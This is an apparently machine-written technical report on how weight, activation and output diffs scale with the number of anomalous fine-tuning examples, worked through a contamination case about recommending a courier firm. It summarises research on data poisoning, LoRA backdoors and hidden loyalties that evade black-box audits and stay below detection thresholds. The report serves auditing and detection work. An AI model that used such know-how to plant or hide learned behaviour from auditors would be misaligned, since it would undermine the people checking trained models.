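# How the size of model diffs scales with the number of anomalous training examples

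## What is a model diff, and what counts as the dose?

A model diff is a measured difference between two versions of a neural network with the same architecture. Researchers can compare the versions' weights (the numbers that training adjusts), their activations (the internal vectors the network computes as it reads a text) or the probabilities they assign to the next token (a word or piece of a word). *Diff Mining* (2026) defines the wider field, model diffing, as the study of how a model's representations and internal circuitry change during fine-tuning (further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset). Most research in the field examines the effect of a whole dataset on a model. This report covers the narrower question of how large a diff a handful of unusual examples leaves, and how its size changes as the number of those examples falls.

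Suppose a company fine-tunes a language model on 2,000 customer-service conversations, then discovers that in 20 of them the assistant recommends a particular courier firm for no reason. Testers ask the model about couriers a few hundred times and find nothing wrong. A colleague asks whether the model's internals changed anyway. To answer, they have to choose a measure of change and something to compare the model with. The number 20 also may not be the right measure of the dose.

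### Three measures

The simplest diff compares weights. Subtract the starting weights from the trained weights and the result is the parameter delta. For a single weight matrix with delta $\Delta W$, the usual summary is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all the squared entries:

$$\|\Delta W\|_F=\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}(\Delta W_{ij})^2}$$

For the same change per entry, a larger matrix has a larger norm. If every entry changes by 0.001, the norm of the change is 1 for a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix and 4 for a 4,000-by-4,000 matrix. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) therefore divides the norm by the square root of the number of entries, $\|\Delta W\|_F/\sqrt{d_{in}\,d_{out}}$, which gives the root-mean-square change per entry, 0.001 for both matrices. Lelle's models use LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains two thin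 matrices whose product $BA$ is the parameter delta. For a 1,536-by-1,536 matrix, LoRA at rank 16 trains about 49,000 numbers instead of 2.4 million.

A norm measures how far the weights moved but not in which direction, so two runs can have equal norms and unrelated deltas. Distance is also a poor guide to what a network does. *Measuring and regularizing networks in function space* (2018) followed networks from three random starting points and found that their weights kept moving apart while their outputs developed in much the same way.

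To compare activations, run both models on the same texts and subtract their vectors at the same layer $\ell$ and token position $j$. Averaging over $N$ texts and taking the length of the result gives

$$\left\|\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h^{\text{trained}}_{\ell,j}(x_i)-h^{\text{start}}_{\ell,j}(x_i)\right)\right\|$$

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compute this mean vector over 10,000 texts unrelated to the fine-tuning topic, at the middle layer and the first five tokens. Averaging brings out a constant shift and hides shifts that vary between texts. If training shifts the activations one way on half the texts and equally far the opposite way on the other half, the mean is zero. Many learned behaviours also depend on a trigger, a feature of the input such as a name or phrase that switches the behaviour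 on. If the trigger occurs in one text in a thousand and shifts the activations there by 5 units, the mean moves by 0.005 units. A large difference can also be misleading, because some directions in activation space have almost no effect on later layers, as Minder and colleagues point out.

On the output side the usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, in nats. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, average it over a set $R$ of token positions in ordinary chats, with $P$ for the starting model, $Q$ for the trained one and $v$ running over the vocabulary:

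$$\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{(x,t)\in R}\;\sum_{v}P(v\mid x_{<t})\,\log\frac{P(v\mid x_{<t})}{Q(v\mid x_{<t})}$$

The order of the two models affects the result. If training raises one token's probability from 0.1% to 10% and scales the others down proportionally, this version gives about 0.10 nats, and the version with $P$ and $Q$ swapped gives 0.37. The text used for the comparison matters more. Lamerton and Roger trained models to promote a politician's interests under narrow conditions, and measured less than 0.006 nats on everyday chats even though the models had learned the behaviour.

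*When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) proves that a small KL divergence can also hide internal differences. The proof uses a model that scores each possible output by multiplying an internal vector with a vector belonging to that output. A second model is built by shuffling the output vectors and moving the internal ones to match. As the output vectors get longer, both models become nearly certain of the same answers and the KL divergence goes to zero. The internal vectors don't change as this happens, and no linear map turns one model's set into the other's. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) extends the warning to student models trained to imitate a teacher's probabilities. Both results concern pairs of models in general. A lightly fine-tuned copy starts with the same internals as the original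 model, so a mismatch on that scale seems unlikely, but a KL near zero still doesn't prove that the internals are unchanged.

The three measures can't be converted into one another. The norm is in units of weight, the activation difference is in the layer's own scale, and the KL divergence is in nats. They also shrink at different rates. Suppose a model gives two possible next tokens 50% each. If training shifts the split to 60/40, the divergence is 0.020 nats. If training shifts it half as far, to 55/45, the divergence is 0.005 nats, a quarter as much. Someone comparing the raw curves could conclude that the outputs recover faster than the internals, when the curves differ only because of how the measures are calculated. It is fairer to divide each measure by its own noise floor, which is the value it takes between runs that differ only in random seed (the number that fixes a run's chance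 choices, such as the order of the examples).

### Compared with what?

Comparing the trained model with the starting model shows the effect of all the training. This works for Minder and colleagues, because each of their fine-tuning sets has a single theme. It is nearly useless in the courier case, because 1,980 of the 2,000 conversations are ordinary and most of the diff will come from them.

Isolating the effect of the 20 anomalous examples requires a control run, a second training run that matches the original except for those examples. Their footprint is the part of the diff that they cause. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) built pairs of language models this way. They trained a standard model on a large English corpus and a perturbed twin on the same corpus with passages, biographies and test questions inserted. The insertions made up about 0.08% of the tokens in the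 smaller corpus they used. The team edited the training sequences in place, so the twins were trained on nearly the same text in nearly the same order. *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data* (2026) reports that the twins still sometimes differ on test questions that were in neither model's training data. The diff between a single pair of runs therefore includes chance variation as well as the footprint.

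Two runs with the same seed can still see their shared examples in different orders, because adding 20 examples to a dataset can reshuffle all the others. In Lelle's experiments, one seed sets the order, the initial LoRA weights and which examples become anomalous, so the spread between seeds includes variation from which examples were chosen.

An investigator can subtract one run's weights from the other's and take the norm, or take the norm of each run's parameter delta and subtract the norms. If ordinary training moves the weights by 10 units and the anomalous examples add 1 unit at right angles to that movement, the norm of the difference is 1, while the difference of the norms is $\sqrt{101}-10$, or about 0.05. Halving the anomalous part halves the norm of the difference but cuts the difference of the norms to about 0.012, a quarter of its earlier value. Subtracting the weights is therefore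 far more sensitive, but the result also includes every random difference between the runs.

### Dose, exposures and fraction

The dose, $k$, is the number of distinct anomalous examples, which is 20 in the courier case. If training makes three passes over the data, the model processes each anomalous example three times, for 60 exposures. The anomalous fraction is 20 out of 2,000, or 1%. If we added another 2,000 ordinary conversations and kept the three passes, the fraction would fall to 0.5%, but the dose and the number of exposures would stay the same.

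Published studies vary different ones of these three quantities, which makes their numbers easy to misread. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, put the same 250 documents into the training data of models of very different sizes. Those documents made up 0.0035% of the tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, a 22-fold drop in fraction at the same dose. Wei and colleagues repeat individual texts up to 256 times, which raises the number of exposures but not the number of distinct texts. In Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, the fraction is a fixed share of the training stream, and exposures accumulate for as long as training runs. At a 10% share, this amounts to about 100 passes over a set of synthetic biographies.

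What counts as a distinct example is also a judgement call. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) train models on 600 examples. The question is worded differently in each, but the answers all come from a list of 208 archaic bird names. The dose is therefore 600 if we count examples, but at most 208 if we count distinct answers.

### Three ways to vary the dose

To plot diff size against dose, an experimenter can either add anomalous examples to a fixed clean set or swap them in for clean ones. They must also decide whether training length may change with the dose. The table shows a toy case with 100 clean examples, batches of 10, and five passes over the data at dose zero. Exposures to clean and anomalous examples are in the same unit.

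| Design | Dose | Training steps | Clean exposures | Anomalous exposures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 0 | 50 | 500 | 0 |
| Add, steps fixed | 20 | 50 | 417 | 83 |
| Add, steps fixed | 50 | 50 | 333 | 167 |
| Replace, steps fixed | 20 | 50 | 400 | 100 |
| Replace, steps fixed | 50 | 50 | 250 | 250 |
| Add, passes fixed | 20 | 60 | 500 | 100 |
| Add, passes fixed | 50 | 75 | 500 | 250 |

Lelle adds $k$ anomalous examples to 546 clean ones, to keep exposure to the clean data constant, and trains for 200 steps of 16 examples. Exposure is only approximately constant, because every run uses 3,200 examples in total, counting repeats. All of them are clean when $k = 0$, and about 2,930 are clean when $k = 50$. This decrease is small, and it would be negligible for 20 anomalous conversations among 2,000.

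Replacement substitutes anomalous examples for clean ones, keeping the dataset the same size. In one experiment, Clarke and colleagues hold the total at 30,000 examples and vary the anomalous fraction from 0% to 100%. Near the upper end, few clean examples remain, so the curve reflects the loss of clean examples as much as the gain of anomalous ones.

When the number of passes over the data is fixed, adding anomalous examples also lengthens training. If every step in the toy case adds 0.1 to the norm of the parameter delta, whatever the examples contain, the norm is 5.0 at dose zero, 6.0 at dose 20 and 7.5 at dose 50. It rises linearly with dose, even though the anomalous content contributes nothing. A control run with 20 extra ordinary examples would also reach 6.0, showing that the extra steps caused the increase.

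This problem has arisen in practice. *SilentCall* (2026) compares the weights of poisoned and benign models after equal numbers of passes, which meant about 200 to 400 steps depending on the size of the dataset. Matching the steps on the 8-billion-parameter model shrank the gap in the weights to below the paper's detection threshold. In studies of dilution, training can get longer as the anomalous fraction falls. Lamerton and Roger hold exposures near 48,000 and repeatedly halve the fraction by adding benign chats, which doubles the training file each time, so a change in the diff could come from dilution or from longer training. Clarke and colleagues check for this by training on the anomalous examples alone for as many steps as their largest mixture took.

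### What shape could the curve have?

The simplest possibility is that the footprint is proportional to the dose. An investigator could then extrapolate from large doses to small ones. If 200 examples leave a footprint ten times the noise floor, 20 examples would leave one about equal to it, and fewer than 20 would be very hard to see in a single comparison.

The curve might instead rise quickly and level off, so that 20 anomalous examples leave almost as large a footprint as 200. Small contaminations would then be easier to detect, but the size of the footprint would be a poor guide to how many examples to look for.

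A third possibility is a threshold below which there is no footprint. Gu and colleagues describe a similar curve for memorised facts. When biographies make up less than a critical share of the training data, their models learn almost none of them, even after thousands of exposures to each. Internal footprints may or may not behave this way. If they do, the value of an empty diff depends on how their threshold compares with the learned dose, the smallest dose at which a behavioural test detects the behaviour. If the two are equal, an empty diff suggests that the model hasn't learned the behaviour, but it can't show that the data was clean. If the footprint's threshold is higher, a model could learn the behaviour and the diff would still be empty.

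In practice, a threshold is hard to tell from a proportional curve that is below the noise floor at low doses, since both look flat there. More seeds would separate them, because averaging reduces the noise and would eventually reveal a small but real footprint. Closely spaced doses also help. Lelle makes this point about behaviour, noting that results from one seed at a few widely spaced doses are not enough to distinguish a sharp jump from a noisy, gradual rise.

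Finally, the curve might rise and then fall. Clarke and colleagues find this for behaviour when they vary the anomalous fraction at a fixed total, with the strongest effect at intermediate mixtures and none when all the data is anomalous. If footprints follow the same pattern, one measured size could correspond to two different mixtures. The colleague in the courier case could also be misled by the shortcut of retraining a fresh copy of the model on the 20 anomalous conversations alone, because that copy might show no effect even if the same 20 had one among the other 1,980.

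## What does theory predict when a few examples are added?

For a simple enough model, we can use calculus to work out how the size of the diff depends on the number of anomalous examples. Suppose training has found the weights $\theta_0$ that minimise the average loss $L$ on $n$ clean examples, and we then add $k$ anomalous examples to the dataset. The influence function, a statistical tool from the 1970s, estimates how far the minimum moves, without the need to retrain. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (Koh, Ang and colleagues, 2019) gives the version for groups of examples.

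At $\theta_0$ the gradient of the clean loss is zero. Write $g_j$ for the gradient of the $j$-th anomalous example's loss at that point, and $H$ for the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of $L$, which measures how steeply the clean loss rises as the weights leave the minimum. If the weights move by a small amount $\delta$, the clean gradient becomes $H\delta$. The anomalous examples contribute about $\frac{1}{n}\sum_j g_j$. At the new minimum the two cancel, so

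$$\delta\;\approx\;-\frac{1}{n}\,H^{-1}\sum_{j=1}^{k} g_j .$$

Here $\delta$ is the footprint in weight space, because the control run ends at $\theta_0$. The inverse Hessian lets the weights move far in directions that the clean data barely constrains. In a neural network, $H$ can have flat or downward-curving directions, where the inverse breaks down. *Groups Don't Move as One* (Choi, Heo and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a damped approximation of $H$ that curves upward in every direction. With this approximation, the estimate is still a sum over the examples.

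### From one example to many

How the length of that sum grows depends on whether the examples pull the same way. Suppose each one alone would move the weights by a distance $u$, and the average cosine between two such movements is $c$. Then

$$\|\delta\| = u\sqrt{k+k(k-1)c}.$$

If the movements align perfectly ($c=1$), the norm is $ku$. If they are unrelated ($c=0$), it is $\sqrt{k}\,u$, the distance covered by a random walk of $k$ steps.

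The 20 courier conversations fall somewhere in between, because they all teach the model to name the same firm but differ in the customer, the complaint and the wording. With $c=0.1$, the norm is 1, 2.6, 7.6 and 33 times $u$ at doses of 1, 5, 20 and 100. It grows roughly as the square root of the dose at first and roughly in proportion to the dose later. Extrapolating proportionally from 33 at a dose of 100 would therefore give 0.33 at a dose of 1, a third of the true value. Most of the extra norm at a dose of 1 comes from content in that one conversation that has nothing to do with couriers.

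Movements can also oppose one another. Choi and colleagues point out that a total near zero may come from many weak effects or from strong ones that cancel. For example, ten conversations praising a firm and ten warning against it might add up to very little.

KL divergence follows a different law. It is zero when $\delta=0$ and can never be negative, so its slope at that point is zero too, and the first term that survives is quadratic:

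$$\mathrm{KL}\approx\tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}F\,\delta .$$

The Fisher matrix $F$ measures how sensitive the output probabilities are to each direction in weight space, averaged over the texts used for the comparison. At a single token position, the right-hand side is half the variance of the change in the logits (the scores that the model turns into probabilities). In the earlier example of a 50/50 split that became 60/40, the gap between the two logits grew by $\ln 1.5$, or 0.405. The variance is $0.405^2/4=0.041$, and half of that is 0.021 nats, while the exact KL divergence is 0.020. *What a Weight Update Buys* (Shiromani, 2026) compared the quadratic form with direct measurements of KL for small movements in language models and found agreement within 4% in 649 of 659 checks.

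The KL scales with the square of the movement, so it grows like $k^2$ when the examples align and like $k$ when their effects on the outputs are unrelated. With a tenth as many examples, the weight norm falls by a factor of 10 in the aligned case and 3.2 in the unrelated case, while the KL falls by factors of 100 and 10. The square root of the KL can therefore be compared directly with the norm. Shiromani found that KL readings in ordinary 32-bit precision stop falling near $3\times10^{-8}$ nats per token, so a curve that flattens there does so because of limited numerical precision.

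The quadratic law holds for the KL between the trained model and its control. The KL from the starting model also contains a cross term between the clean movement and the anomalous one. Suppose clean training moves some output by 1 unit and the anomalous examples add 0.1 in the same direction, in a model where KL is half the squared movement. The anomalous examples then raise the KL from the start by 0.105, from 0.5 to 0.605, while the KL from the control is only 0.005. If they push the other way, the KL from the start falls. The cross term is proportional to $k$ in the aligned case, so the same experiment can give a linear or a quadratic curve depending on the baseline.

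The law also assumes that a larger dose moves the weights further in the same direction. Direction strongly affects how much the outputs change. Shiromani compared updates from released models with random weight changes of equal size. Updates from supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers) changed the outputs about five times as much in KL, and updates from preference training, which teaches a model to favour one answer over another, changed them between 378 and 22,570 times as much. The direction also drifts during training. In Shiromani's supervised runs on a half-billion-parameter model, KL grew roughly as the 0.6th to 1.0th power of the distance the weights had moved, rather than as its square. Those curves track training time, not dose, but if a growing dose rotated the weight change in the same way, the $k^2$ rule would fail.

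### One feature, worked in full

The formula is a straight-line approximation, and a small example shows where it bends. Take a linear model with a feature that never occurs in the clean data. In each of the $k$ anomalous examples the feature equals 1 and the correct output is 1. The model has one weight $w$ for the feature, starting at zero, and a ridge penalty (a cost on the squared weight) holds it back with strength $\lambda$. Training minimises

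$$\tfrac{k}{2}(1-w)^2+\tfrac{\lambda}{2}w^2 .$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $-k(1-w)+\lambda w=0$, so

$$w=\frac{k}{k+\lambda}.$$

If the outputs are Gaussian with variance 1, the KL between this model and one with $w=0$, on inputs that contain the feature, is $w^2/2$. Finally, suppose testers notice the behaviour only when $w$ exceeds 0.5. With $\lambda=20$:

| Dose $k$ | Straight-line estimate $k/\lambda$ | Weight $w$ | KL (nats) | Behaviour visible? |
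|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.048 | 0.0011 | No |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.200 | 0.020 | No |
| 20 | 1.00 | 0.500 | 0.125 | No (exactly at the limit) |
| 100 | 5.00 | 0.833 | 0.347 | Yes |

The learned dose is 21 examples. Five examples, about a quarter of that, already produce 40% of the weight the behaviour requires. The weight $w$ doesn't jump between 20 and 21 examples, so the jump in the result comes entirely from the test's cut-off. Many tests of language models have such a cut-off. If the model always outputs its most probable token, the courier's name appears only once it is more probable than every alternative, however much its probability has risen before that.

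The weight also levels off. Going from 20 to 100 examples raises it by only two-thirds, because each example's gradient, $w-1$, shrinks as the model fits the pattern. The curve bends when the number of examples is near $\lambda$. In a real network, short training, weight decay and competing clean data resist the change, so it is hard to predict where the curve will bend.

The KL column is the best case for an auditor because every test input contains the feature. A rare feature dilutes the average KL, just as a rare trigger dilutes the mean activation difference, and this lowers the whole curve by a constant factor.

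### Errors for groups of examples

The straight-line estimate in the table is 5% too high at a dose of 1, twice the true value at 20 and six times the true value at 100. Koh and colleagues found the same problem when removing data. They trained logistic regression models on five datasets and removed about 1,700 groups from each, ranging from 0.25% to 25% of the training examples. They chose most of the groups to be as coherent as possible. The estimated effects ranked the groups in almost the same order as retraining did, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.99, but their sizes were often badly wrong and usually too small. They note that the bias reverses when examples are added, so the estimate tends to be too large.

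The ridge model reproduces both errors. Removing all 100 examples lowers $w$ by 0.833, but the influence formula, applied at the trained model, predicts a drop of 0.139. The trained model fits the examples well, so their gradients are small and removing any one of them has little effect while the other 99 remain. Koh and colleagues also derive a correction for removing identical copies of one point. With its signs reversed for addition, the correction turns the linear estimate $k/\lambda$ into the exact value, $k/(k+\lambda)$.

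In high dimension, the standard formula has a separate error that affects even single examples. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) shows that when a model has about as many parameters as training examples, removing just one example can change the Hessian noticeably, and the formula then underestimates the effect. It did so for a single mislabelled picture of a car added to an image classifier's training set. The paper's correction rescales each example's influence separately. This worked well across the datasets tested, but it relies on the examples being fairly unrelated. For the 100 identical examples above, it changes the prediction only from 0.139 to 0.140.

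Estimating the effect of near-duplicates requires a term for pairs of examples. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (Heo, Yun and colleagues, 2026) adds one that discounts examples with overlapping effects, and its estimates tracked retraining better on six combinations of dataset and model, the largest of them a small image network. Language models are much larger, and their training rarely reaches a minimum. *MAGIC* (2025) avoids relying on a minimum by differentiating through every step of the training run, with the random seed fixed. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) describes the resulting linear predictions for removed data as near-perfect. However, the method works only for smooth training procedures, and *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) had to modify training to make it smooth enough. Linear behaviour at small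 doses therefore seems achievable in deep networks, but it can't be assumed for an arbitrary training recipe.

*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid et al., 2025) finds that some training examples drastically change the distribution of models produced by different random seeds without necessarily changing the average. Averaging over seeds would miss an effect that leaves the average unchanged.

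These errors change the size of the footprint but don't eliminate it. In a smooth model, the first-order footprint is zero only if the examples' gradients sum to zero, which happens when they cancel out or when the model already fits the examples.

### Adam and gradient clipping

In practice, the path that training takes affects the result, though the derivation ignored this by assuming that training ends at a minimum. Most language models are trained with Adam or its close relative AdamW. These optimisers keep running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient, and divide the first by the square root of the second. Rescaling the gradient therefore has little effect on the step.

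Suppose that only the anomalous examples affect a certain weight, and that they all give it the same gradient. With Adam's usual settings (averages that decay by factors of 0.9 and 0.999 per step), one isolated exposure moves the weight by a total of about 32 times the learning rate, regardless of the gradient's size. If anomalous examples instead appear in a share $p$ of the training steps, with $p$ well above one in a thousand, the average gradient is proportional to $p$. Adam divides this by the root mean square of the gradient, which is proportional to $\sqrt{p}$, so the average step is also proportional to $\sqrt{p}$. Over a run of fixed length, the movement therefore grows with the square root of the number of anomalous examples, even though their gradients align perfectly, and the KL grows in proportion to the number instead of its square. On weights that the clean data also moves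 strongly, the clean gradients dominate the divisor, so the movement grows in proportion to the number of anomalous examples.

So Adam can make a few examples change the model more than the influence formula implies. Ignoring this makes predictions considerably less accurate. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, estimated the effect of dropping one example from one training step, then checked the estimates by retraining. For GPT-2 at the lowest learning rate, estimates from a formula built for plain gradient descent had a rank correlation of 0.48 with the retraining results, compared with 0.84 for a formula that accounts for AdamW. For the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, the correlations were 0.33 and 0.67, and they fell to 0.16 and 0.28 at a learning rate twelve times higher. *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (2026) reports a larger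 gap for a related measure, with a correlation of about 0.11 without the correction for Adam and above 0.99 with it.

Gradient clipping, which shrinks any batch gradient longer than a set limit, works in the opposite direction. If the limit is 1 and the clean part of a batch's gradient has length 0.6, an anomalous example that adds 2 at right angles brings the total length to 2.09. Clipping then scales everything by 0.48, which reduces the anomalous part to 0.96 and the clean part to 0.29. The model therefore learns less from both the anomalous example and the ordinary examples in its batch, and both changes show up in the diff. But clipping multiplies the gradient by a positive number, so it can't reduce a nonzero gradient to zero.

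### Rounding

Rounding can erase small weight updates. Many training runs use bfloat16, or bf16, a 16-bit number format with only eight significant binary digits. *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates* (2026), on models that control robots, states that rounding erases every update smaller than 1/512 of the weight's size, and some updates up to 1/256. If a run stores its weights only in bf16, even a thousand such updates leave the weight unchanged. Shiromani found that this froze 99% of the weights in a half-billion-parameter model at a learning rate of $5\times10^{-7}$, and between 36% and 46% at $5\times10^{-5}$.

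The usual remedy is to keep a master copy of the weights in 32-bit precision, where small updates accumulate until they are large enough to change the lower-precision weights. With such a copy, at most 0.2% of the robot model's weights stayed unchanged in a step. Rounding the finished model for release can still create zeros in the parameter delta. In *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026), exact zeros make up 14% of the delta for one Qwen model, and 39% and 52% for two later training stages of the OLMo models. These zeros matter less than their number suggests. When Shiromani repeated a preference-training stage of another OLMo model and rounded the result, 48% of the weights matched the starting model bit for bit, but the update's effect on the outputs, relative to a random change of equal size, changed by only 3%.

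Rounding can enlarge a small weight diff. Suppose the true difference between two models is $d$ per weight, and neighbouring bf16 values are a larger distance $s$ apart. If the weights are spread evenly between grid points, a share $d/s$ of them will round to different values, each differing by $s$, so the root-mean-square difference is $\sqrt{ds}$. If the true difference is $s/100$, the saved models differ by $s/10$, which is ten times the true difference. As the dose falls, the measured norm therefore shrinks only as the square root of the true norm.

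The weight diff is exactly zero only if rounding erases every difference across hundreds of millions of weights. This could happen in a very short run at a tiny learning rate, when neither the run nor its control moves any weight far enough to leave its starting value. But two models with identical weights compute identical outputs, so rounding that erases the whole diff also erases the learned behaviour. If the behaviour survives, the weight diff can be smaller than the noise floor but can't be exactly zero, whatever the mechanism. Activation differences and KL aren't guaranteed to be nonzero, since both depend on which texts the investigator uses.

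### Thresholds in what the model learns

In some models, the best solution ignores the anomalous examples when there are too few of them. *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers* (Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald, 2024) analyses layers in which two matrices are multiplied together, as in attention (the part of a language model that moves information between tokens) and LoRA. Weight decay, which steadily pulls every weight towards zero, acts on each matrix separately. In the paper's simplified two-layer network, training sets every pattern weaker than the weight decay penalty exactly to zero, whereas the same penalty only shrinks the patterns in a network with a single matrix.

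The one-feature example shows why. Replace $w$ with a product $ab$ and penalise $\frac{\lambda}{2}(a^2+b^2)$. The cheapest way to reach a given $w$ is $a=b=\sqrt{w}$, at a cost of $\lambda w$ instead of $\frac{\lambda}{2}w^2$. For a very small $w$ the old cost was negligible compared with the gain in fit, which is about $kw$. The new cost is proportional to $w$ as well, so learning the feature pays only if $k$ exceeds $\lambda$:

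$$w=\max\left(0,\;1-\frac{\lambda}{k}\right).$$

With $\lambda=20$, $w$ is exactly zero at doses of 1, 5 and 20, whereas the single weight had previously reached 0.5 at a dose of 20. At 100 examples, $w$ is 0.8. The dose needed to pass the behavioural limit of 0.5 also rises, to 41 examples. From 21 to 40 examples, the model has changed internally but the behavioural test does not detect it, so even with a true threshold, a diff is more sensitive than the behavioural test over some range of doses.

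Ordinary fine-tuning probably doesn't get close to this zero, because the result describes the end point of training and weight decay is slow. At a learning rate of $10^{-4}$ and the common decay setting of 0.1, weight decay in AdamW shrinks the factors by only about 1% over a thousand steps. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) found that default decay leaves attention matrices close to full rank even after pretraining, and that a setting of 1.0 roughly halved the rank of one of the two attention products. Kobayashi and colleagues see signs of the effect in the released weights of Llama 2, so it is more likely to appear in long pretraining with strong decay.

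Competition for capacity can also produce thresholds. Gu and colleagues explain their critical share of biographies by comparing the model to someone packing a knapsack. A model of limited size lowers its loss most by storing the information that reduces loss most per unit of capacity, and below a certain share of the data, the biographies don't reduce it enough to be stored. In that idealised account, the model stores no information about them. The jump also appears in the loss on unseen text, so an all-or-nothing accuracy score did not create it. In the experiments, training time rose steeply as the share fell. At a 25% share, reaching 40% accuracy took more than twice as many steps as even an exponential fit predicted. This makes the facts practically unlearnable, but it doesn't prove that they leave the model unchanged.

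I would not apply this threshold to the courier case. The critical shares were in the tens of percent for models that had to store unrelated facts about hundreds of thousands of invented people, whereas a preference for one firm takes up almost no capacity. Gu and colleagues also find that the critical share falls as models get larger.

Learning can also happen in stages. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) predicts that an example's influence rises and falls during training and peaks when the network switches from one kind of solution to another. An influence estimate made between switches could therefore miss an example that becomes important soon after. Near a switch, a few examples might determine whether it happens before the run ends. The size of the diff would then jump as anomalous examples are added, instead of following any of the smooth laws above.

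### An upper bound from differential privacy

Differential privacy approaches the question from the other end, by limiting how much any example is allowed to matter. A training procedure is differentially private if changing one person's data barely changes the probability of any result, which in practice means adding noise on purpose. Bun and Steinke (2016), in *Concentrated Differential Privacy*, define a version called zero-concentrated differential privacy, with a single parameter $\rho$. Let $M(x)$ be the random model that comes from training on dataset $x$. For any two datasets that differ in one entry, and for every $\alpha>1$, the definition requires

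$$D_\alpha\big(M(x)\,\|\,M(x')\big)\le\rho\,\alpha .$$

Here $D_\alpha$ is the Rényi divergence of order $\alpha$, which approaches the KL divergence as $\alpha$ approaches 1. Bun and Steinke prove that if the datasets differ in $k$ entries, the bound becomes $k^2\rho\,\alpha$, so the KL divergence is at most $k^2\rho$. Dwork and Rothblum had already proved a nearly tight version of this result for an earlier privacy definition in *Concentrated Differential Privacy* (2016).

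The factor of $k^2$ arises for the same reason as before. Suppose a procedure publishes a number plus Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, and one entry can shift the number by at most $\Delta$. Then $\rho=\Delta^2/2\sigma^2$. In the aligned case, $k$ entries each shift the number by $\Delta$ in the same direction, so the total shift is $k\Delta$. The KL is then $k^2\Delta^2/2\sigma^2 = k^2\rho$, which equals the bound, so the bound is tight.

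This KL compares two distributions over trained models, not the next-token probabilities of one pair of models. The bound also applies to anything computed from the model, including its chats and the result of any audit. With $\rho=0.01$, five changed examples allow at most 0.25 nats. By a standard inequality, no test's detection rate can then exceed its false-alarm rate by more than 35 percentage points. At ten examples the limit is 71 points, and at 20 the inequality gives no useful limit. The older and more common definition, with parameters $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, stops giving a useful bound at around $\ln(1/\delta)/\varepsilon$ changed examples, which is about 14 for $\varepsilon=1$ and $\delta=10^{-6}$.

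These bounds don't predict a footprint. Ordinary training adds no calibrated noise, so it has no useful value of $\rho$. Where a value exists, it covers the worst case over all datasets and entries. If the procedure publishes a long list of noisy numbers and 20 examples shift it in unrelated directions, the KL divergence is at most about $20\rho$, so the bound of $400\rho$ is at least about 20 times too high. If the 20 examples only repeat what the model already learns from the clean data, the divergence may be close to zero, but the bound is still $400\rho$.

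## How large is the difference between two runs without any anomalous examples?

Ordinary training is random even though it adds no calibrated noise, so two runs on the same data produce different models. Two LoRA runs with different seeds can end up further from each other in weight space than either is from the starting model, while behaving almost identically. An investigator looking for the effect of 20 courier conversations has to distinguish it from this random variation.

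### Where the variation comes from

Two runs can differ because training draws random starting values for any new weights, shuffles the examples, and runs on hardware that doesn't always add numbers in the same order. Full fine-tuning of an existing language model usually adds no new weights, which leaves the shuffling and the hardware as sources of difference. LoRA does add new weights, in pairs of matrices where one starts at random values and the other at zero.

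The hardware matters because computers round after every addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the total slightly. A graphics processor (GPU) splits each sum into many parts, and the order in which it combines them can vary. *TOPLOC* (2025), which proposes a way to verify model outputs, also cites differences between GPU models and software versions as causes.

These rounding differences grow quickly. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) started several pretraining runs of a one-billion-parameter model from identical weights, with the same seed, code and settings. After one step, at least 93 of the 99 weight tensors differed between runs. The distance between runs was 0.00025% of the norm of the weights after that step and about 2% by step 100.

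Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) studied this growth in *The Butterfly Effect* by removing all other randomness from training. In image classifiers that started from random weights, changing a single weight at the beginning sent two otherwise identical runs to different solutions. The same change had much less effect when made 0.5% of the way through training. Pretrained networks were orders of magnitude more stable, although more pretraining sometimes made language models less stable during fine-tuning.

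This complicates the comparison with a control run, because adding any 20 conversations, anomalous or not, would slightly change the course of training. A fairer control for the courier case therefore puts 20 ordinary conversations in the same positions. Comparing it with a second control that uses 20 different ordinary conversations shows how much of the difference would arise without anomalous content.

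Varying either the initialisation or the data order alone seems to produce most of the variation in final loss between runs. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained groups of five 300-million-parameter models. The standard deviation of the final loss was 0.0082 when both varied, 0.0076 when only the initialisation varied, and 0.0072 when only the data order varied. If the two sources were independent, the standard deviation with both varying would have been about 0.0105. These figures are imprecise, because five runs give a standard deviation only to within about a third.

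Changing the seed may not change every random part of training. In *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), which studied models that process images and text, the seed set the initial weights but not the order of the examples, so all three runs in each group saw the data in the same order. The paper describes its reported spread as a lower bound.

### How far apart the runs end

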